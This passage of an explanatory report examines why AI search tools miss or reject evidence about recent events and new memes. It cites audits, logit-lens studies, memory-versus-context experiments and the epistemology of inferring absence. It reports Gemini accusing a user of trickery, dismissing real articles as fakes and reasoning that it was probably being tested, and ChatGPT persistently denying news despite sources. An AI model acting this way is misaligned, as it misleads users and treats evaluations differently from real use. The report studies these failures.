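Some companies may have found a way around such limits. Reddit has sued Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that copies Google's results pages and sells access to them. Reddit objects that Perplexity obtained Reddit posts through these copies, according to Masnick and Cushing on the blog Techdirt. A judge has allowed Reddit to go ahead with its claims, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Google's own suit over the copying of its results failed in July 2026, although Google may file it again. A search tool's access to Reddit posts therefore depends partly on lawsuits, and a tool could lose access without any change to its model.

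At the end of October 2026, Reddit announced that it would restrict access further with a "logged-in only experience" (Gach, 2026, *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse*). Fehrensen (2026), in *Ende des offenen Webs*, explains the move as a way to protect Reddit's data from AI companies that do not pay for it and to collect better information for advertisers. A crawler without an account or a license would then lose access to threads that anyone could once open. The effect on a particular tool would depend on its company's agreement with Reddit.

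Much less evidence has been published on AI tools' access to TikTok and Discord. Most Discord conversations take place on servers that people have to join, so a crawler that follows public links never reaches them. TikTok videos have public pages, but the joke is often in the sound or the picture, and the text may be only a caption and some hashtags.

Images cause a similar problem. Sherratt and colleagues collected 507,127 images from confirmed Know Your Meme entries and made them searchable by appearance and, where possible, by the words in them. Of these images, 37.1% had no usable text, so the researchers could index them only by appearance. An ordinary text search could find such an image only through the words around it. Searching by appearance does not solve this, because similar pictures can mean quite different things, and a meme's meaning depends on history that the picture does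 not contain. The collection also leaves out video.

### Queries that miss the page

A page can be in the index and still not appear because the model wrote a poor query. Kale had two annotators examine samples of wrong answers in which the model had searched. For the questions about changed facts, the sample was 75 answers per model, and the annotators sorted them by cause:

- In 39–47% of cases, the query was poor, for instance because it left out an important name or condition.
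- In 40–53%, the query was sound but the sources were outdated, unreliable or insufficient.
- In 7–16%, the model found the right information but did not use it correctly.

The figures for GPT-5 add up to 107%, so at least one must be wrong, but the pattern is the same for all four models. Searching again seldom fixed a failed attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 76.1% of questions after one search and 26.6% after two. Models tend to search again when the first results are unhelpful, so the second search may not have caused the lower accuracy.

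These were mostly questions about who holds a post, where the right search terms are obvious. Slang is probably harder to search for. A new phrase may be made up of ordinary words, so the results fill with pages that use those words in their ordinary sense. A new spelling may look like a typo, as it did in the Google overviews that Schwartz described. Models also rewrite questions into more formal search terms, which works well for a question about cancer drugs but may remove the exact wording that a meme page contains. None of the studies here measured how often this happens with slang.

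Kale's Google comparison suggests that many of the missed answers were easy to find. With just the top two results, every model scored at least 19 percentage points higher than with its built-in search. Part of the gain comes from searching on every question, and the two set-ups also used different search engines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better queries.

Outside search does not always do better. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4, a newer model, did substantially worse with third-party search tools than with OpenAI's own. Its questions were harder and often required several steps. A simple search for the user's question may be enough to identify a current officeholder but not to solve a problem that requires the model to combine information from several pages.

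### The Stanford and Together AI audit

Suzgun and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University and the AI company Together AI, ran the largest test of where chatbots' answers about news go wrong. On each of the 14 days from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected the top 15 stories from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to turn each service's daily stories into 25 multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as a number, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots with search available answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers.

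Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a small advantage because it wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little.

Three language models then classified the 1,497 errors.

| Type of error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved nothing sufficiently relevant | 581 | 38.8% |
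| Retrieved a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

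The top two rows account for 71.5% of the errors. In the second row, the chatbot often accurately reported what a page said, but the page was about something slightly different from the question. It might give a country's crude oil imports when the question asked about all imports, or use a different story about the same person. For a meme, the equivalent would be explaining an older joke with a similar name.

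All three models agreed on how to classify only 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. The categories also do not separate the causes described above. "Retrieved nothing sufficiently relevant" could mean that no search ran, that the query was poor, or that the index had no suitable page. The audit therefore shows that finding the right source was the main difficulty, but not which part of the search needs repair.

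Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about fast-changing facts, the models' errors mostly arose after they had retrieved the necessary evidence, because conflicting pages misled them. The difference probably lies in the questions. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions came from a set that experts had revised until leading models consistently failed, while the BBC questions usually asked for one detail that a single article stated plainly. A question about a meme that only a few pages mention is closer to the BBC questions, since there is less conflicting material and more risk of finding nothing. Walters and colleagues also showed that a model may find a page but not open it.

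Suzgun and colleagues repeated the US and Canada questions with search switched off to measure how much it contributed. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 46 for Grok 4. Grok averaged 0.8 errors on each day's 25 questions with search and 12.2 without it. Its high score depended heavily on what it retrieved, so a missed search would lower its accuracy more than GPT-5's.

The multiple-choice format also raises the main scores, because a chatbot can rule out wrong options without finding the article. The researchers tested this on April 6, 2026, by asking the same questions with and without options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2–71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The chatbots ranked in the same order both ways, though the drop ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to about 22 for GPT-4o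 mini.

People seldom offer a chatbot five options, so the lower scores are closer to ordinary use. The graders also marked a reply as wrong if it said that it could not find the answer, so the scores do not mean that 30% of the answers contained false statements. The questions were still unusually helpful, since they stated the date and described the event accurately. In a separate test, the researchers added false details to some questions, and scores fell much further.

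### Hindi questions and English pages

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. Gemini 3 Flash still scored 90.0% in Hindi, but GPT-5 scored 75.4% and GPT-4o mini 54.6%.

The chatbots could read and write Hindi well, so Suzgun and colleagues looked at the sources they cited. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited the English Wikipedia most often, with 3.1% of citations, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. Aaj Tak, a mainly Hindi outlet, had 2.2%. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot answered 10%, which accurately reflected the 10–12% given by an English-language industry site it had found, but the question was about the BBC report.

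Nine of the ten most cited sites across the whole audit were mainly in English, although five of the six services were not. Yet accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of that in English. A preference for English sources can therefore explain the Hindi gap only if it reduces accuracy more in Hindi than in the other languages, perhaps because search indexes cover Hindi pages poorly or mishandle different spellings of Indian names.

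Two features of the test may have widened the gap. The BBC's Hindi service published more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did poorly on these in every language. When the researchers compared stories on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favor English results more than it would for a user in India. They did not repeat the test from India.

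This suggests that language can make an obscure meme even harder to find. A joke that is well known in Hindi may have no English page. If the tool searches English sources, it will find either nothing or something else with a similar name.

### Why a new meme is harder to find than a BBC story

The BBC is a favorable choice for testing search because search engines index it well, its journalists write clearly, and its top stories usually appear in other outlets too. The audit's questions also named the people, places and events involved, which gave the chatbots good search terms. Suzgun and colleagues expect lower scores for less prominent sources.

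A search is much more likely to find something about a topic if many pages cover it. If there are *n* such pages and the search has a probability *p* of returning each one, independently of the others, then the search recall, or the chance of finding at least one, is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 30% chance for each page, search recall is 30% for a topic with one page and 97% for a topic with ten. A tool that often misses individual pages can therefore still do well on major news, which many pages cover.

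One obstacle can hide many pages about the same topic, and this is a bigger problem for memes than for news. Ten newspapers that report the same event have different owners, crawler rules and wording, so an obstacle that hides one report may not affect the rest. Ten threads about a new joke may all be on Reddit, use the same slang and depend on the same missing video. A tool without access to Reddit would miss all ten.

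## Why does a model reject or overlook evidence it has been given?

A tool can retrieve a page that answers the question and still give a wrong answer. In 8.2% of the errors in the BBC audit, chatbots overrode the evidence with their own reasoning or beliefs. A model may also not open the page, or may read it and still repeat an outdated fact. In a few recorded cases, models have called genuine pages fake.

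### Answers from snippets alone

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff developers had given for any of the models. The facts cover drug labels, company finances, athletes' clubs, deaths, senior executives and the classification of chemicals. Each fact has an old value and a new one, so the researchers could tell outdated answers from other mistakes.

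The researchers first tested Luna with its ordinary web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same ten saved search results for each fact. If the page with the correct answer was not in the top ten, they inserted it, so no model could fail because the search had missed the page.

One of Luna's errors with its ordinary search involved PayPal. The prompt gave the date, August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss is the company's CEO. Luna ran a single search, limited to PayPal's website, for Chriss's name and a few words about leadership. It received 18 results, opened none, and replied that he was CEO, citing paypal.com. Enrique Lores had become CEO on March 1. The query probably contributed to the error, since searching a company's site for an executive by name favors pages from that person's time in office. The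 citation led to an outdated article, so a user who checked it would have found apparent confirmation.

Models gave stale answers more often when they relied on search snippets without opening the pages. Across all seven configurations in the saved-results test, 6.4% of snippet-only answers were stale, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. For athletes' clubs, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Still, skipping the pages often does no harm. With its ordinary search, Luna skipped them more than half the time, yet 93.5% of its answers to simple open questions were correct, excluding abstentions.

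The snippets help explain the high rate for athletes. For 72% of these facts, at least one snippet gave the new club, and for 70%, at least one gave the old club. A model that reads only the snippets often has to choose between the two clubs. For drug labels, however, only 8% of the facts had the new wording in any snippet, so a model could rarely learn what had changed without opening a page.

The overall comparison may exaggerate the benefit of opening pages. Three of the seven configurations skipped the pages in more than half their searches: Google's Gemma 4 31B with and without reasoning, and Alibaba's small Qwen3 8B. These three also had the highest rates of citations that contradicted their answers. The snippet-only group therefore contains many answers from models that handled sources poorly in general.

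Stale answers often cited pages that contradicted them. When the researchers asked open questions and requested sources, this was true of 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale claims, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current ones. Opening the link would have exposed most of these errors, though not the one about PayPal.

Error rates may be higher in ordinary chat, because most of the test prompts required a fixed answer line. In a separate test without search, adding that line reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points. On the other hand, Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and larger models may read more carefully.

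### Supplying the page and repeating the question

Walters and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they don't have to choose a page. They took 50 footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026 and asked three models whether each still played for the old club. The table shows how often the models wrongly said yes.

| Evidence available | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
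|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt almost eliminated the error for Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. But it both gave the models the full text without their having to open the page and removed the snippets naming the old club. Gemma never opened a page in the search condition, even for the claims it handled correctly, so its results do not show how much each change helped.

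Search can introduce errors, as it did with Qwen. Without evidence, Qwen accepted only one outdated claim, perhaps because it abstained on or rejected almost everything. With search results, it accepted 16. It still accepted eight with the right page in its prompt, so giving a small model the right page does not guarantee that the model will use it.

The second intervention changed where the question appeared. In a search session, the question comes first, followed by the retrieved text, which can be very long. The researchers took 157 failed attempts at a task in which the model had to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts. They reran them, repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened, and the model answered correctly in 41 of the 157 (26.1%).

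The recovery rate ranged from 1 of 22 for Gemma without reasoning to 4 of 7 for Gemma with reasoning. The rate without reasoning may be low because the reminder appears only after a model opens a page, and Gemma seldom opens pages in that configuration. Some failures might also have been corrected on a second attempt without the reminder, although the researchers minimized random variation where the models allowed it. Repeating the question seems to help, but most failures remained.

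### How an old answer survives

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each adjusting the numbers that determine the next word. Researchers can convert the numbers at an intermediate layer into scores for possible next words, which roughly show what the model would output if it stopped there. Walters and colleagues used this method, called the logit lens, to examine how Gemma, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen handled players' transfers.

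Each model received two versions of a prompt. Both gave a short list of facts that named a player's old club, then asked for the current one. Only the second version included the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page. The difference between a club's scores under the two versions shows how much the page raised or lowered the model's support for that club.

Anthony Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. With the page added to the prompt, Qwen answered Barcelona, but gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle when given the same prompt. At one late layer in Qwen, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96.

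The table gives the average changes in the last third of the layers. The scores are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Final answer | Cases | Change for the new club | Change for the old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
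| Qwen3 8B | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |

Even when the model gave the old club, the page had increased support for the new one, but it had not weakened the old answer enough. When Qwen and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club typically ranked higher for several layers before the old club overtook it near the last layer. When Gemma failed, the old club stayed ahead.

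The researchers measured the scores but did not change them to see whether the answer would change too, so these readings don't show that the scores caused the answer. The prompts also stated the old club, so the page conflicted with the prompt as well as with any memory of the old club from training.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, ran a causal test on a related problem that involves no retrieval. They studied cases in which a model had learned both an old and a newer holder of a post, such as a head of state, but favored the old one. The four open-weight models they tested did this in 4.1–10.3% of the cases in which they could recall the newer name. When the question included a date, as in "As of 2024, who was…", the models gave the newer name in 61–81% of the cases where they had favored the old one.

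The researchers then copied the model's internal state at a single layer from a run with the dated question into a run with the undated one. This switched the answer to the newer name in 72–85% of cases, depending on the model, so the state at those late layers can determine which of two remembered answers the model gives. This doesn't show that the same layers settle a conflict between memory and a web page. And if a fact changed after training, the model has no newer name in memory, so adding a date to the question can't retrieve it.

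### Memory against a contradicting document

Current models generally accept a statement that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Before each question, the models were given one false sentence that stated a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time.

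The models resisted more if they had already answered. When the conversation included the model's own earlier answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence, Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. This may partly explain why ChatGPT, having already denied Maduro's capture, kept denying it after a blogger sent a list of sources. But both models still gave way in most cases, so an earlier answer alone probably doesn't explain such a persistent denial.

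Once a model had answered, it was more likely to keep its answer if the fact was well known. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick changed its answer on 84.6% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 53.8% of those about the most-viewed. Instructions had an even larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, the share of answers that followed the sentence they were given fell from almost 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

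All the contradicting sentences were false, so following them was a mistake unless the user wanted an answer based only on the text. A model that accepts 99% of contradictions will accept both true updates and false claims. Making it accept fewer contradictions would reduce errors from false claims but lead it to reject more true updates, unless it can also distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

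Older experiments produced different results on how often models keep a learned answer when a passage contradicts it, and Jeripity Venkata attributes part of the difference to how the researchers wrote the passages. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in existing passages, and models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. Swapping a name can leave other details that still point to the original answer. Real pages about recent changes may have a similar problem if only part of the text is up to date.

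Facts that change over time may be harder to update than the stable facts in these tests. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is disputed predicted resistance to new evidence better than the subject's popularity did. This fits the outdated answers about officeholders and athletes. But the correlation with change over time was modest (−0.27, according to Jeripity Venkata), so many other things must influence whether a model accepts the evidence.

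No single component seems to control whether a model relies on its memory or on the text it is given. Researchers have identified attention heads, parts of a model that pass information between words, that tend to favor one or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles when the conflict between memory and text changed slightly. Adjusting one head may therefore not reliably make a model use its sources.

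### Real articles dismissed as fakes

In November 2025, Google gave AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy access to Gemini 3 the day before its release. The model kept answering that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results from 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it, according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reprinted. Its training data apparently ended in 2024.

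In his own post, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Karpathy adds that the model called real Wikipedia entries AI-generated and listed supposed "dead giveaways". The model also cited tiny details in image thumbnails as proof that they were fake. Karpathy then realized that he had not turned on the Google Search tool. Once he did, Gemini ran a search, accepted the date and apologized.

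The articles Karpathy supplied were genuine both before and after he turned on search. The model may have treated pages from its own search tool as more trustworthy than material from a user, who could have altered it. But search also gave it many more pages at once, and Karpathy thought he might have been using an early version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. One conversation cannot show which of these mattered most.

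A date after a model's knowledge cutoff is poor evidence that a user's screenshot is fake. People use models long after the training data ends, so later dates and unfamiliar events are to be expected. Some caution about screenshots is still reasonable, since people do fake them.

Similar suspicion can arise with search switched on. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post by the blogger jefftk, quotes reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed before answering. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the 2026 dates and references to a second Trump term as signs of an "alternate reality or satire".

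Another example involved a question about the vice president hosting Charlie Kirk's show after Kirk's death. In its reasoning, Gemini wrote that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that it was probably being tested. It treated the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test. According to jefftk, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, so such suspicion need not lead to a denial, and a user who sees only the final answer would not know about it.

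Users of earlier Gemini models had complained of the same thing. In a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user wrote that the models treated 2025 as the future or treated anything newer than their knowledge as a "typo/mistake".

Telling a model the date may not fully solve the problem. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for the current year and also had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where "was" implies that 2024 is over and "will" implies that it is still to come. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer 94.6% of the time, but shifted the verb tenses to match only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore repeat the date correctly while still using verb tenses that fit an earlier year. The study did not test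 whether this makes a model doubt news articles.

### Where the suspicion comes from

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* traces this behavior largely to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, often written by another model. A knowledge cutoff alone does not explain the behavior, because every model has one. The DeepMind team gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and a second model checked each response, including its reasoning, for doubts about the year.

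The team then took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned and trained it on answers to 10,000 prompts. The model showed the confusion about dates when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when other companies' models had. The prompts and the underlying model were the same in both cases, so the confusion came from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

In 734 of the prompts, either Gemini's answer or the alternative answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for just those prompts was enough to produce the confusion, and replacing just those answers removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, because the model still picked up the behavior from the remaining Gemini answers. A developer who finds this problem may need to supply better examples as well as remove bad ones.

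Gemini is probably not the only model family affected. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick, informal test on Google's Gemma models and found that their responses also expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than responses from Alibaba's Qwen did. Most of the published evidence concerns Google's models.

### Outdated facts and unfamiliar things

Most of these experiments studied facts that had changed, so a specific old answer competed with a specific new one. Denials of major news, such as Maduro's capture, can involve the same conflict, and Luna's answer about PayPal also implied that Lores's appointment had not happened. The results for stale facts therefore apply fairly directly to such cases, if a search ran and returned the news.

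A model usually has no earlier explanation of a new meme that could conflict with a page about it. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that a model should be less likely to reject a page about something obscure than one that contradicts a famous fact. This may not hold for a phrase that already means something else, such as a common expression that has become a joke, because its ordinary meaning could compete with the new one much as Newcastle competed with Barcelona.

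The closest measure of denials in Walters and colleagues' data is an error they label "wrong rejection". They do not define it, but it most likely means that a model rejected a true, up-to-date statement. In the saved-results test, it occurred in 568 of 2,640 replies (21.5%) to prompts that the researchers could match to Luna's earlier run. Some of these replies may have said only that a page did not support the statement. Even outright rejections would have denied a new fact about a known person, company or product, rather than the subject's existence.

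An unfamiliar subject does not always lead to a denial either. In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked older models to judge claims as true, false or unknown without using search. GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 7.5% of claims from before 2024 and 29.0% of claims from after its cutoff. It still gave a true-or-false verdict on most of the newer claims, and those verdicts were no better than chance.

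The suspicion seen in Gemini is closer to denying that something exists, because the model dismissed whole articles and events instead of preferring an older value. Such suspicion could also explain why Google's AI Overview called DOGE fictional while linking to a page that described the agency, although nobody has shown that it does. This error may be particularly likely with memes, because the pages that document them are full of edited images, invented stories and deliberate jokes. A model that looks for signs of fakery will find plenty of them on a genuine page.

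## When does finding nothing show that nothing exists?

Suppose a tool searches for a meme, reads every result and finds no page about it. Whether it can say that the meme does not exist depends on how likely the meme was to exist before the search, and how likely the search was to find it if it did.

### The probability after an empty search

Let *p* be the prior probability that the thing exists, before anyone searches, and let *r* be search recall. A search is empty if it returns no page about the thing, even if it returns other pages. Assume for now that there are no false hits, meaning pages that seem to document something unreal.

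A search can then come back empty in two ways. Either the thing exists and the search misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or the thing does not exist, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that the thing exists after an empty search is the share of these cases in which it is real:

P(exists | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

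People usually ask about things they have seen, so *p* might be 0.9. Out of 1,000 questions about memes, 900 would then be about real memes and 100 would not. If the memes are supposedly old and famous, recall might be 0.95. The search misses 45 of the 900 real memes and finds nothing for the 100 unreal ones, so 45 of the 145 empty searches, or 31%, concern a real meme. If the memes supposedly appeared yesterday, recall might be 0.3. The search then misses 630 of the real memes, which account for 86% of the 730 empty searches. A tool that denied a meme's existence after every empty search would therefore usually be wrong when asked about new memes, though it would usually be right when asked about old and famous ones.

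When a search fails to find a meme, the probability that the meme exists is below 5% only if the search's recall exceeds about 99.4%. In the example, the search could miss at most five of the 900 real memes. The table shows how the result changes with other starting points.

| Search recall | Prior 90% | Prior 50% | Prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search ran) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 41% | 7% |
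| 0.7 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.995 | 4% | 0.5% | 0.06% |

A tool's recall for a particular question is uncertain, which makes denial harder to justify. The formula then uses the average recall. Suppose a search would certainly find the meme if it worked, but there is a 1% chance that it failed completely, perhaps because the index lacks the only site that covers the meme. Average recall is then 99%, and an empty search still leaves an 8% probability that the meme exists. So even a 1% chance of complete failure keeps the probability above 5%.

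Searches sometimes return false hits. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013) that *Der Spiegel* published an online obituary of the elder George Bush in December 2012, while he was still alive. If searches return such a page for 20% of unreal things, fewer of those things produce an empty search, and the 86% in the example rises to 89%.

### Why a second search adds little

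A second empty search lowers the probability that a meme exists only if it could have succeeded where the first failed. If two searches each have a recall of 0.3 and fail independently, both miss a real meme 49% of the time, and the probability that the meme exists falls from 86% after the first search to 82% after the second. At that rate, it would take 15 empty searches to bring the probability below 5%. If the second search always fails when the first does, the probability stays at 86% however often the tool repeats the search.

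Different queries to the same index fall in between. Suppose the index has a page for 40% of new memes, and each query has a 75% chance of finding a page that is there. One search then has a recall of 0.3, as before. A second query with different wording raises recall to 0.375, which leaves an 85% probability that the meme exists. More queries can't raise recall above 0.4, so the probability never falls below 84%. Five empty searches may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Searching a different index would help more, unless both indexes lack the same forum.

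### Databases that list everything

Computer scientists faced a similar problem with databases in the 1970s. A database normally stores true statements, such as which flights exist, and leaves out the much larger number of false ones. A system that answers questions from the database needs a rule for statements the database does not contain. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named one such rule the closed-world assumption. Under this rule, the system treats any positive statement it cannot prove from the database as false. In his example, an airline database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so he concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

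Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is treated as unknown. Reiter shows the difference with a small table of four teachers and three students. Teachers *a* and *b* teach student B, and the table does not link *c* or *d* with B. If someone asks who does not teach B, a closed-world system returns *c* and *d*. An open-world system returns no names, because the table never states that *c* and *d* do not teach B. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter all the negative facts too, and even this small example has eight.

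The closed-world rule is convenient, but Reiter stresses that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether *a* teaches student C, it could not use the rule, because the missing entry would then imply that *a* does not teach C.

The rule can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database records that a meme began on either TikTok or Discord, but not which. The system cannot prove that the meme began on TikTok, so it treats that claim as false. It does the same for Discord, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, where each statement contains at most one positive claim.

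Imielinski (1999), in a review also titled *On Closed World Data Bases*, calls the two assumptions "equally reasonable" ways of interpreting a database. The choice depends on what the database is for. An airline intends its timetable to include every flight, so a flight's absence is evidence that it doesn't exist. A web index contains whatever its crawlers could reach, and nobody has committed to including every meme. A tool that concludes "this meme does not exist" from an empty search is applying a closed-world rule to an open-world source. It could still use the rule with a current timetable or an official list of members of parliament, if it has the complete list.

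### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or that it is true because nobody has disproved it. Textbooks often list both forms as fallacies. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton argues that people often use such arguments properly in everyday conversation, but he also examines notorious misuses, including the Salem witchcraft trials and the McCarthy hearings.

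The textbook chapter *Arguing from Ignorance* recommends checking whether the body of knowledge is closed and whether someone has searched it extensively. A month spent searching an incomplete archive fails the first test, and a glance at a complete timetable fails the second. An AI search tool looking for a new meme may fail both, since the index has gaps and the tool may run only a few searches.

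Researchers who review medical evidence have the same difficulty when a search finds no studies. *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing*, which examines these "empty reviews" in nursing, gives three possible reasons: no studies exist, the search missed them, or the reviewers found relevant studies but excluded them under overly strict criteria. A search tool can make this last mistake when it finds a forum thread about a meme but dismisses it as unreliable. One drug review, *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, says that the only negative claim a search can support is "not identified by our search".

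The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" goes too far. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it to answer critics who pointed out that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Pedersen and Kallestrup think he was wrong to use it. In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober analyzed the slogan using probabilities and argued that it cannot be literally true. He read it charitably as meaning that absence of evidence is usually not much evidence of absence.

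Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The probability that a meme exists before a search is a weighted average of the probability after finding a page and the probability after finding none. If finding a page would raise the probability, finding none must lower it. The size of the drop depends on how likely a real meme was to leave a page that the search could find. Yudkowsky gives the example of fossils, which form so rarely that a missing one is only weak evidence that a species never lived. In the example of yesterday's meme, an empty search is very weak evidence of absence, lowering the probability from 90% to 86%.

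### "If that were true I would have heard about it by now"

Every day, people conclude that something hasn't happened because they haven't heard about it, usually without searching for anything. For instance, you can know that no world war has begun this morning because you would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) is about this kind of reasoning.

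*Spreading the Credit* (Palermos, 2015) lists five conditions that Goldberg considers together sufficient for such a belief to count as knowledge if it is true. The table applies them to a search tool that finds no page about an event or a joke.

| Goldberg's condition | Capture of a president | Joke that began yesterday in one forum |
|---|---|---|
| Some source tends to report such things | Yes, news outlets worldwide | Perhaps only the forum itself |
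| The source reliably finds and publishes the truth | Yes, for the basic fact | No, most jokes get no explanation |
| Enough time has passed | Yes, within hours | Probably not |
| No report has turned up | Yes, if the tool read what it found | Yes, if the tool read what it found |
| A report would have reached the person relying on the source | Yes, if a search ran | Doubtful, if the forum blocks crawlers |

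ChatGPT's front-page argument about Maduro in April 2026 failed the last condition because ChatGPT had apparently not seen the front pages. In the formula, a search that never ran has a recall of zero, so it leaves the prior probability unchanged.

A model's failure to find a report of a joke also proves little if the model skipped the page containing the joke.

*Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a 2022 newspaper column by Goldberg, describes a friend who made the same kind of mistake. When Goldberg mentioned that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, the friend confidently denied it because he assumed he would have heard about it. But the decline had received relatively little coverage, so not having heard about it was poor evidence that it hadn't happened. Goldberg adds that many people still expect their local news to be thorough, although the number of local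 outlets has dropped dramatically. An AI search tool would make a similar mistake if it treated a forum joke as likely to be covered as widely as a presidential election.

Goldberg wants to show that such beliefs are justified partly by the society that supplies the news. Palermos replies that good coverage only makes the inference possible, and that the justification depends on whether the person has accurate expectations of the coverage. If Palermos is right, a search tool needs both a large index and a realistic estimate of what it contains on the topic to justify a denial. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* similarly links people's ability to infer that something is absent to knowledge of their own ability to detect it.

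Goldberg wrote mainly about people who investigate and report. Pedersen and Kallestrup adapt his conditions to other sources, such as eyesight, by asking whether the source tracks the facts and makes the evidence available. They show that a lack of evidence can justify denying a claim if, for a high proportion of claims in that area, a person has evidence exactly when the claim is true. A search index might come close to this standard for the deaths of presidents, but not for jokes posted on forums.

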